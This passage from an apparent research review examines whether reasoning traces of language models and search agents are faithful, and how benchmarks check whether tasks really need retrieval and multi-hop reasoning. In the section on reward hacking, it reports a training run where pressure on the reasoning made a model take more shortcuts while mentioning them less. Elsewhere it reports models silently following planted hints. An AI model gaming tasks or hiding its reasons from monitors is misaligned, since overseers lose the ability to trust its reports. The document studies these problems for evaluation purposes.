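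The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the pipeline (98.9%) and seventh with the Sonnet judge (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used the same classifier. The paper reports 74.4% for the phrase search alone, but its results by hint type imply about 82%, so the 74.4% figure is uncertain.

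Researchers also disagree about how to judge the reasoning when a misleading cue does not change the answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their original answer despite such a cue in 67 to 76% of cases, and that many of them did not mention the cue in those cases either. If the cue had no effect, reasoning that omits it still accurately describes what produced the answer. The omission is a failure only if the reasoning is supposed to cover everything relevant that the model saw.

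### Editing the reasoning

Cue tests also don't show whether the reasoning affected the answer. Evaluators can test this by changing the reasoning and having the model answer from the altered text. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

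The results of such edits can be ambiguous. If the answer stays the same after an evaluator inserts a mistake, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. If the answer changes, it may have depended on the reasoning, or the damaged text may have confused the model.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used edits to challenge conclusions others had drawn from cue tests. They worked mainly with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. As in earlier studies, most traces behind changed answers (at least 80%) did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced each of these traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint.

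They also further trained a model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without written reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. They conclude that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should cover. Suppose a hint points to C, the model writes an argument for C without mentioning the hint, and replacing the argument with dots changes the answer. The argument helped produce the answer, and the hint helped produce the argument. A reader can learn from the trace which text led to the answer, but not why the model argued for C, which is usually more important when deciding whether to trust the answer.

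Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more attempts. They generated 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. If n traces switched to the hinted answer and c of these mention the hint, then

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With eight such traces, two of which mention the hint, faithful@1 is 25% and faithful@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. For the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or in black squares beside the answer options, extra attempts made little difference.

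Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that compression causes many of the omissions. But faithful@k goes up with k whenever some traces mention the hint. A model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its traces on every question would score 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, at k = 16. A user normally reads one trace, so the low single-trace rate matters more in practice.

### Reading the model's activations

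Written reasoning can also mislead by continuing to weigh options after the model has settled on one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this with three methods, each of which predicts the model's final answer from an unfinished trace:

- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicts the answer from the activations so far.
- For a forced answer, the evaluator cuts the reasoning off and has the model choose an option immediately.
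- A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the option that the reasoning has settled on, if there is one.

If the probe and the forced answers are accurate long before the reader is, the model has information about its answer that the text does not show. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and on GPQA Diamond, which requires several steps of reasoning. The table compares how quickly each method's accuracy rose over a trace. A value near 0 means the two methods improved at the same rate.

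| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the hard questions, the gap almost disappears for DeepSeek-R1, but about half of it remains for GPT-OSS-120B, so the contrast between easy recall and hard reasoning is much weaker for that model. A value near 0 doesn't mean that the methods were equally accurate, since the value would also be near 0 if a probe were more accurate than the reader by a constant amount.

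One easy question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence from the start.

The word "performative" may be too strong, because checking an option can still be useful when a model already favours it. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that was correct for an older version. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. Most of the later reasoning was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right, but it still corrected some answers.

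They also examined points where the text changed direction, such as a reconsideration or a sudden realization. These occurred 0.045 times per step in ordinary DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, compared with 0.020 in traces where the probe stayed above 90% throughout. That is only about a twofold difference, although the paper's abstract describes such changes as occurring almost exclusively alongside large shifts in the model's confidence. The changes in the text also didn't consistently come just before or just after changes in the probe.

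A probe can show that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. The forced answers help because the model itself has to produce them. Neither method can show why the model favours an option, so a model that followed a hint without mentioning it could look the same as one that recalled the fact.

### Labelling single traces

These experiments mostly measure rates over many runs, but a user with a single trace wants to know whether that trace is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a test for this, built from more than 1,000 traces by four models on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each trace as faithful or not, looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps or an argument that considers only one side.

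| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, 23% of the traces with correct answers were unfaithful, so a right answer does not guarantee faithful reasoning. (The paper puts the three groups other than correct and faithful at nearly 40% of all traces, but its counts give 49%.)

The annotators' final agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, though they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. But their agreement about the text is not evidence of how the model reached its answer. They would label a flawless argument "faithful" even if the model had picked its answer first, and they might label an argument "unfaithful" for skipping a step that the model really did skip. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such labels measure only plausibility. A detector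 that does well on this benchmark has learned to find the signs that experts look for, which is useful for catching bad reasoning but can't confirm that a good argument reflects how the model actually reasoned.

### Reasoning that has to be written out

Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU, with a relative drop of 44% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 32% for DeepSeek-R1. This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' finding that written reasoning tracked the model's progress better on GPQA.

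Both can be true, because a hint provides a shortcut. A model needs no chemistry to copy the option that a professor recommends, however hard the chemistry question is. A LessWrong comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* raised this objection to cue tests in general, arguing that the models left out reasoning so simple that they could do it without writing anything down. Reasoning that takes many dependent steps may have to appear in the text, because the model needs to read its earlier steps to complete the later ones.

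*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* supports this with tests on 11 models. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When a model had to compute the answer from the hint, its rate of following the hint without mentioning it was rarely above chance. Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had similarly argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be informative even when it is not fully faithful.

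This is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning on hard tasks, but it supports a fairly narrow claim. If a model needs to write out a step, the text will probably contain that step or some trace of it. The text may still omit whatever made the model prefer one line of argument to another. Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that on MMLU, probes could predict the answer earlier in the largest model they tested than in the smaller ones, so a stronger model may need to write little for a task that a weaker one has to work through in writing.

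### Fewer admissions, more shortcuts

A fall in the number of admissions can look like better behaviour when behaviour has actually got worse. Google reported a case of this in October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026) presented its safety work on a new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The figures come from a small training run, not part of any production model, which Google analysed to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google looked at reward hacks, which are shortcuts that score well on a task without doing it properly.

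During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who counted only the hacking-related terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving much better. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned, which is about four times as many unmentioned hacks.

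In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although it is only one comparison between two runs. Google could detect the problem because it measured shortcuts in the solutions separately from mentions of them in the reasoning. A cue test has the same advantage, since a change in the answer shows the cue's influence whether or not the reasoning mentions it. An evaluator who only counts mentions of shortcuts in the traces can't tell whether a low count means that the model took few shortcuts or that it rarely mentioned them.

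### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators can run few of these tests on commercial agents. Anyone can add a cue to a question, but the newest GPT, Claude and Gemini models and OpenAI's deep research agent show users only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the cue, evaluators can't tell whether the original reasoning left it out or the summarizer did. They also can't edit the hidden reasoning or use probes, which require access to the model's activations. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from open-weight models.

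Final answers are a poor substitute for the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 open-weight models had followed a hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to that hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
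| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case, with such words in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and none of its 819 answers. Young's method probably exaggerates the gap, because the word lists include ordinary terms such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", and a reasoning text of several thousand tokens is much more likely than a short answer to contain one by chance. An answer may also have omitted what the user had just said because the user already knew it. But an agent can be influenced by web pages that the user has never seen, so an omission from its answer would matter more.

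Models may also do some of their reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written steps. If the released model works this way, even an evaluator with the complete written reasoning would see only part of the process.

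### How far the results carry over to agents that search

The written reasoning of retrieval-augmented agents can probably also omit something that decided the answer, or continue after the model has settled on one. These agents run on the same kinds of model and write their reasoning in the same way, so it would be surprising if searching removed both problems. The measured rates may not carry over, because they come from four-option questions with a conspicuous hint in the prompt. An agent working through dozens of web pages could do better or worse.

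An agent's written reasoning can also affect the answer by shaping its searches, which a closed-book model's reasoning cannot do. Suppose an evaluator changes "Ruiz comes from Corvane" in the invented Velden Library run to name another town. The agent might then search for that town's river, find a different document and give a different answer. To measure only the reasoning's direct effect on the answer, the evaluator would have to keep the retrieved documents fixed when changing the reasoning. Measuring its full effect would require letting the agent search again. The reasoning could have a large effect through the searches even if the last paragraph before the answer has almost none.

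Evaluators could quite easily adapt forced answers to agents. In the Velden run, the evaluator would stop the agent after each step and ask it to name the river. If the agent named the Tessel before it had found document 3, the last search served at most to check an answer it already had. Boppana and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen most often on simple factual questions, which the model can answer from memory. When the agent needs facts it has never seen, it can settle on the right answer early only by guessing.

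Cue tests need more adaptation, because an agent's cues are mostly in its search results. Selvam and Ghosh found that adding headings and lists to a document attracted more citations from GPT-5.4. An evaluator could build a cue test on this by changing one page's layout or position, then checking whether the reasoning gave layout or position as a reason in the runs where the answer changed. Reasoning that discussed only the page's contents would have omitted the cause of the change. Many cues are helpful, though, as when a good source ranks first. If Cornish and Rogers' result for helpful hints holds outside logic puzzles, an agent's reasoning is least likely to mention these cues.

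## Whether a task required search and multi-step reasoning

An agent can run a dozen searches and write pages of reasoning before giving an answer it could have produced without them. To find out how much searching and reasoning a task requires, evaluators test what models can answer without documents and write questions that models are unlikely to be able to answer from training alone.

### What counts as depth

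"Reasoning depth" can mean the length of the written reasoning, the number of searches, or the number of dependent facts a question needs. A fact is dependent if the agent needs another fact to look it up. Researchers call each link in this chain of facts a hop, and a question with several hops a multi-hop question. *SoK* (2026), an overview of retrieval-augmented agents, credits *HotpotQA* with turning multi-hop questions into a benchmark.

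The invented Velden Library question has three hops, from the library to its architect, from the architect to Corvane, and from Corvane to the Tessel. Suppose an agent searches for "Velden Library architect", then "who designed the Velden Library", then "Velden Library designer name". It gets document 1 each time, and after each search it writes a paragraph about whether Ana Ruiz might have been the engineer instead. The trace now has three searches and a lot of reasoning, but the agent has found only one of the three facts.

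More reasoning effort can even coincide with worse results. In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on hard search questions at three levels of reasoning effort. It answered 27.2% correctly without extended reasoning, 34.5% at high effort and 16.5% at maximum effort. At maximum effort, 75.5% of its runs went over the limit of 40 tool calls. The limit probably caused much of the drop, but regardless of the cause, the extra activity did not indicate deeper reasoning.

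The number of dependent facts is the better measure because it describes the question rather than the agent's output. But the number depends on what the agent already knows and which pages it can find.

### Shortcuts and remembered answers

A question designed to require three hops can take fewer. One page may contain several of the facts, or the wording may reveal one, as it would if the Velden question mentioned Corvane. An agent can also sometimes guess the answer. If the library stood in a region with one well-known river, the agent could name that river without identifying the architect.

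An agent can skip one hop or all of them if it remembers the relevant facts. One that remembers who designed the library needs two searches instead of three, and one that remembers the Tessel needs none, though it may still search for "Tessel Corvane" to confirm its answer. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) found that models could often answer questions in older multi-hop sets from memory, or in fewer steps than their labels indicated.

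*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) looked for signs of this kind of confirmation in traces from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. It traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model it analysed, more than half of the queries contained information that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. The paper concludes that agents mostly search to check what they already believe.

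That reading is plausible, but BrowseComp questions describe their targets through indirect clues, so even an agent with no idea of the answer has to propose candidates and test them. A better measure would be how often an agent searches for the correct answer by name before any retrieved document has mentioned it.

### What the closed-book baseline shows

The closed-book baseline, a model's score without search or documents, is the simplest check on whether questions require retrieval. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) measured it on 3,869 questions from five common sets in *Think Big, Search Small*, a July study of agents that divide the work between a planner and several searchers. The table shows the share of answers that matched exactly, alongside the scores of single agents with search.

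| Model | Closed-book | With search | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 36.65% | 37.24% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.58% | 31.38% | 12.80 |

(The score with search is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper gives the closed-book model only as "DeepSeek", so the two versions may differ.)

With search, DeepSeek scored almost six points higher than Qwen3-32B, but the baseline suggests that this lead came from information DeepSeek had learned in training and that searching helped Qwen3-32B much more. Cai and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-32B write the final answers in their main experiments. If they had used DeepSeek, they could not have determined whether a higher score came from better searching or from information the model had learned in training.

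The researchers removed 256 questions that their agent answered without searching, which left the 3,869. DeepSeek could still answer more than a third of the remaining questions from memory, so an agent's decision to search is weak evidence that it needed to.

Subtracting the baseline gives only a rough correction, because search can lose answers as well as gain them:

score with search − closed-book score = (right only with search) − (right only without search)

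For DeepSeek, the difference is 0.59 points. If it kept every answer it had remembered, search gave it new correct answers to 0.59% of the questions. That share could be as high as 37.24% if search replaced all its remembered answers with wrong ones. The two totals are not enough to determine the actual share.

An experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that such losses can be large. It removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models averaged 26.1% closed-book but only 6.2% with search, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Different instructions may explain some of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation, so a model that dropped a guess it found no support for may have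 been following its instructions.

The baseline also depends on how evaluators measure it. The 44.5% figure includes every question for which at least one of four attempts was right. A model with an independent 14% chance of success on each attempt would score about 45% by that rule. *RECON* (2026), a test of how agents reason over long records, instead told models to abstain when unsure. It removed questions that at least two of three models answered correctly without documents, which eliminated 190 of 1,604. This filter keeps questions that only one of the three models can answer without documents, and a later model may be able to answer many more of the remaining questions that way.

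Partial memory is harder to detect. A model that knows the architect but not the river fails the Velden question closed-book, but it still has one fewer hop to make. Evaluators could improve on subtraction by recording results for each question and reporting accuracy on those the model repeatedly fails without documents, though this would not rule out partial memory either.

A high baseline can result from benchmark contamination, which means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, or from the model learning the same facts elsewhere, such as from Wikipedia. Cai and colleagues interpret DeepSeek's score as a sign of contamination, but a high score alone does not prove it. Keeping test questions secret prevents contamination but does not stop a model from answering with facts it learned elsewhere. Contamination does occur. Wang and colleagues cite a report from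 Anthropic that BrowseComp answers had leaked into public data.

### Questions about recent facts

One remedy is to ask about events after a model's training. LiveBrowseComp has 335 human-written questions. Each has at least one clue that depends on a fact from the 90 days before the question was written. The facts come from six regularly updated sources, including a film database, earthquake records and a list of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out widely reported events and excluded any question that at least one of three people could solve within 30 minutes.

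All the models scored below 2% closed-book. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The falls ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 25 to 40 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

In a separate test, people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the new questions are not much harder for people, and the paper concludes that the models' scores fell because they could no longer rely on memory. If so, scores should have fallen most for the models that remembered the most. The table shows the six models for which the paper also reports a closed-book score on BrowseComp-Plus.

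| Model | Closed-book (any of four attempts) | BrowseComp, with search | LiveBrowseComp, with search | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

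MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score, but its fall was close to the others' and smaller than GLM 5.1's. Either memory explains only part of the falls, or closed-book scores are a poor measure of how much memory helps during a search. Retrieval could also be harder for agents than for people. Many of the recent facts are in databases, where a person can use filters and search forms, while the agents could mainly send queries to one search service and fetch pages.

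An agent may also be able to answer a question without using its recent clue. One sample question asks for the year of a flaw in an email marketing tool. It describes a different flaw, disclosed in 2026, then identifies the tool partly by a severity score 0.7 points higher than that flaw's and partly by two PHP files with very similar names. An agent might find the tool from the file names and never look for the 2026 flaw. Reviewers checked whether older pages could replace the recent ones as evidence, but the paper doesn't describe a check for clues that a solver could skip.

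EvoBrowseComp, which has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, automates the writing of questions and checks them for shortcuts. Three agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 build each question. The first gathers facts from the web and writes a question whose answer depends on a fact from 2026. The second discards unreliable facts, as well as older facts that are too well known. The third converts the question into a graph of entities and their relations, and looks for routes to the answer that bypass part of the chain. If the Velden question also mentioned that the river flows past the library, the graph would contain a direct route from library to river, and the question would go back for revision. But the graph contains only what the question states, so this check cannot detect a web page that gives several of the facts at once.

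The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 46.2% of the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. Wang and colleagues compare three models' English scores with the BrowseComp scores their developers reported. The English scores were lower by 28.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27.0 for Qwen3.5-397B and 22.8 for GLM-5. These differences are weak evidence about memory, because the developers may have allowed more than 40 tool calls and the new questions may be harder. People solved only 22% of them within two hours. In a sample of 400 questions, about 12% failed at least one human check on their evidence and wording, which limits how high any agent could score.

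DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 6.3% of the English questions and 10.3% of the Chinese ones without tools, even though it came out in 2025 and so cannot have learned what happened in 2026. Some answers may have been guessable, or public before the events took place. A model can therefore score a few per cent closed-book without remembering the recent facts.

Questions about recent facts also stop testing search once those facts appear in models' training data. LiveBrowseComp appeared in May 2026, so models trained since then may be able to answer its questions without searching. Wang and colleagues plan to replace questions every year, which may be too slow if developers release models several times a year.

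### Invented names in place of real ones

Invented facts do not age in the same way, provided that the questions stay out of training data. To build FictionalHot, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSeek*, took a 10% sample of questions from seven ordinary sets and had GPT-5 replace the real people and things with invented ones. Taylor Swift, for example, became Lila Starling. GPT-5 also wrote an encyclopedia-style article for each invented entity, which the researchers added to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows exact-match scores for systems built on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a simple average for the seven original sets.

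| System | Original sets | FictionalHot |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 18.1% | 0.1% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning, without search | 27.1% | 0.3% |
| One search before answering | 30.4% | 1.2% |
| Search-R1 | 38.5% | 3.4% |
| ReSeek | 42.3% | 6.1% |

On FictionalHot, the closed-book scores fell almost to zero, as intended, but so did all the other scores. The loss of memorized answers cannot explain the whole drop. On the original sets, Search-R1 scored 11.4 points higher than the model trained without search. If memory were the only difference between those sets and FictionalHot, Search-R1 should have kept roughly that lead, but it scored only 3.4% on FictionalHot.

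Retrieval is one likely cause. Systems that search by meaning may represent made-up names poorly, and they have to find an article about Lila Starling among millions about real people. The rewriting could also have produced questions that the new articles do not clearly answer. Giving the agents the right article directly would distinguish between these explanations, but Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

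ReSeek scored almost the same on FictionalHot with 3 billion parameters (5.9%) as with 7 billion (6.1%), and the ReSeek paper concludes from this that FictionalHot isolates reasoning from stored knowledge. But when nearly every answer is wrong, a better and a worse reasoner will also score about the same.

### Paired versions of the same task

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) avoids the retrieval problem by supplying the document. Its 1,200 factual tasks consist of 12 questions about the opening section of each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. Each task also has ten fictitious versions with new names, dates and numbers. Rules keep these versions coherent by preserving the order of events, making parts add up to their totals and keeping lifespans realistic. Comparing a task with its own fictitious versions largely removes the differences in difficulty that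 complicate comparisons between separate question sets.

Some questions require reasoning, such as arithmetic or working out how long something lasted, rather than only copying a fact from the document. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the names and numbers, all nine models scored lower on the fictitious versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 points (7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). These drops are much smaller than those on FictionalHot. This is true even for Llama-3.1-8B, which dropped 6.6 points and is about the size of the models tested on FictionalHot. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but it suggests that unfamiliar names alone did not cause the large drops on FictionalHot.

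The remaining drop could have occurred because the models could no longer answer from memory or because the replacements made the text unnatural. Some evidence suggests that unnatural text isn't the whole explanation. The same fictitious documents came with reasoning questions whose answers the replacements didn't change, and only three of the nine models did significantly worse on those. If odd names and numbers made the documents harder to read in general, these scores should have fallen more consistently. However, a model that recognized the original story could still have answered these questions correctly from memory.

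Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether models recall answers instead of reasoning. Among wrong answers to the fictitious reasoning questions, only 1.0 to 3.2% matched the answer to the original question. They conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of failure, which seems right for the fictitious versions, but the result is weaker evidence about the factual ones. Once the Apollo programme has an invented name, nothing in the question prompts a model to recall the real date, even if it relied on recall to answer the original. Abbas and colleagues kept the real names and changed only the numbers, which makes recall easier to detect.

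Partial replacement is closer to their method. Accuracy fell as Tighidet and colleagues replaced up to about half of the names and numbers, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A document that mixes real and invented facts seems harder than an entirely invented one, probably because it conflicts with the model's knowledge about the familiar names. More written reasoning did not remove the effect. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between factual and fictitious accuracy over all questions was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high.

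MemoReason cannot measure search, because the model never has to find anything. An evaluator could extend it by placing each document in a searchable collection and running every pair again. The gap between the paired versions when the document is supplied would show the effect of familiarity, and any additional gap when the model has to search would show the effect of retrieval. Using real but obscure names in some versions would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of unnatural text.

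### Finding the step that failed

A low score on a multi-hop question doesn't show which hop went wrong. AgenticRAGTracer therefore supplies the intermediate questions along with the final one. For the Velden question, these would be who designed the library, where Ana Ruiz was born and which river runs through Corvane. An agent that answers all three separately but fails the full question has trouble planning the steps or combining their answers. If it fails only the question about Ruiz's birthplace, it more likely failed to find document 2 or misread it.

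The set has 1,305 questions, each with two to four hops. Some are sequential, like the Velden question, and others compare things that the agent can look up in any order. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles. Automatic checks removed a question if a model could answer it from memory or with any one of its supporting documents missing. Three people then reviewed each remaining question.

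These checks used GPT-4o-mini by default, which has less built-in knowledge than some of the models tested. In the paper's example, the question is which theological perspective is associated with the denomination of a church in Amherst, Victoria. The agent has to find that the church was Wesleyan Methodist, and then that Wesleyans are associated with Arminianism. A model that can supply the second fact without searching needs only one search.

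On sequential questions, GPT-5 gave an exact match for 48.4% with two hops, 33.3% with three and 22.6% with four. That looks like a special weakness with long chains, but simple accumulation of errors predicts almost the same numbers. If each hop succeeds independently with probability p, then

p² = 0.484, so p ≈ 0.70, p³ ≈ 0.34 and p⁴ ≈ 0.23

GPT-5 may therefore be no worse at the fourth hop than at the first. The evidence is thin, since only 84 sequential questions have four hops, but it shows that a falling score alone does not establish a limit on depth.

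The paper blames failures on reasoning that stops too early or runs on too long. These are its results for some of the models on the four-hop sequential questions:

| Model | Exact match | Average depth reached | Steps when right | Steps when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.6% | 2.40 | 4.48 | 8.25 |
| o4-mini | 21.4% | 2.11 | 4.72 | 7.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.3% | 0.94 | 4.50 | 7.03 |
| Search-R1 | 6.0% | 0.90 | 4.17 | 4.50 |
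| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.8% | 0.93 | 4.17 | 2.76 |

Qwen2.5-72B took seven steps on average when it was wrong, but its average depth over all the questions was less than one hop, so counting its steps would badly overstate its progress. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop early. The long runs did not necessarily cause the failures, since an agent may keep searching because it hasn't found the answer. The three-hop figures are also doubtful, because the step counts for sequential and comparison questions are almost identical for every model, which suggests a copying error or pooled data.

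Locating a failed hop does not prove that it caused the wrong answer, so *When Failures Propagate* (2026) introduces a fault at a chosen hop and then lets the run continue. An evaluator could also use AgenticRAGTracer's intermediate answers to correct a failed hop and continue the run. Zhan and colleagues did not include this test in their analysis of early errors.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey from November 2026, reports that most studies still rely on final-answer scores and on question sets from before agents could search repeatedly. Final-answer scores can hide differences in how well models search and reason. In *AgentHop*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were within one point of each other in accuracy on questions about linked scientific papers, although Opus retrieved more of the evidence and Sonnet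 was better at combining what it had.

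## Whether the agent adapts when evidence or tasks change

An agent may find every fact it needs to answer a question and still keep an early conclusion that a later document contradicts. The trace of a finished run doesn't show what the agent would have done with different documents, even if the written reasoning accurately describes how the agent reached its answer. To find out, an evaluator has to change the evidence or the task and compare the agent's behaviour before and after.

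### Transfer and revision

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides adaptation into transfer and revision. An agent transfers if it can apply what it learned on one task to others with the same underlying structure. It revises if it changes a hypothesis during a task because new evidence counts against that hypothesis. Kim and Kim propose tests for both abilities, using ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles and games, as their case. They don't test retrieval-augmented agents or report scores for any model.

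To test transfer, the evaluator writes two versions of a task and decides in advance which part of its structure the solution depends on. Any change in the agent's behaviour should match the change in that structure:

ΔC ~ ΔB

Here C is the structure, B is the behaviour, Δ is the difference between the two versions, and ~ means that the differences correspond by a standard the evaluator sets. In one ARC-AGI puzzle, coloured cells move down within their columns. A related puzzle adds a grey background but keeps the rule, so a solver that has learned the rule needs no new method. In another, connected cells must move down together as one object, so the method has to change. A good test includes both kinds of variation, because a solver that ignores all changes would pass a test that only changed the background. Kim and Kim took these puzzles from an existing set, so the comparison is an illustration,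 not a controlled experiment.

For revision, new evidence should change the agent's current decision, which should then change what it does next:

ΔE → ΔZ → ΔB

E is the evidence so far, Z is a decision the evaluator can observe, such as a stated hypothesis or a search query, and B is the behaviour that follows. In one ARC-AGI game, the player steers an object by clicking on a white and a dark-grey endpoint. Suppose an agent believes that only the white one can move. Clicking the dark-grey endpoint makes the two swap roles, which contradicts that belief. An agent that revises its beliefs will drop this one and use the swap in later moves. An agent may also win by clicking around until the level ends, but this shows only that it can search, not that it can revise its beliefs.

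Kim and Kim look for three signs of real adaptation. The agent should respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't (relevance), revise only the part of its reasoning that the new evidence affects (specificity), and respond similarly to similar changes across tasks and repeated runs (consistency).

### Changing the Velden documents

Both kinds of test can use the invented Velden Library run. Suppose the searchable collection also contains a page saying the Orle runs through a town called Aldmere.

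| Change | What the agent should alter | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Document 2 gives Ruiz's birthplace as Aldmere instead of Corvane | The town in its reasoning, the third search, the answer and the citation | The architect's name and the first two searches |
| Document 1 gives the library's opening year as 1996 instead of 1994 | Nothing, unless it mentions the year | The searches and the answer |
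| The question asks about the town where the architect studied | The second search and everything that depends on it | The first search |
| The question asks about a different library | The names | The order of the three lookups |

The top two rows test revision, and the bottom two test transfer. If document 2 says Aldmere and the agent still searches for the river in Corvane, it has ignored the evidence. If it searches for Aldmere's river but answers "the Tessel", the evidence changed its search but not its final answer. An agent that starts to doubt who designed the library has reacted to a relevant change, but too broadly. If editing only the opening year changes the answer, the evaluator has reason to suspect that chance partly caused the changes after the birthplace edit.

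Invented names help here because the agent can't already know where Ruiz was born. If the architect were real, an agent that read an unexpected birthplace might sensibly run another search to check it.

### Revision or another try

An agent that receives feedback and three more attempts could do much better without using the feedback, because extra attempts alone raise its chance of success. If each independent guess has a 20% chance of being right, at least one of four guesses will be right about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴).

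Kim and Kim's remedy is to copy the run just before the new evidence arrives and continue each copy with the same budget of searches, tokens and attempts. One copy receives evidence that contradicts the current hypothesis. The others receive confirming evidence, irrelevant evidence or nothing new. Extra tries now help every copy equally, so the evaluator can measure revision as a difference:

effect of the evidence = P(changes the decision | contradicting evidence) − P(changes the decision | irrelevant evidence)

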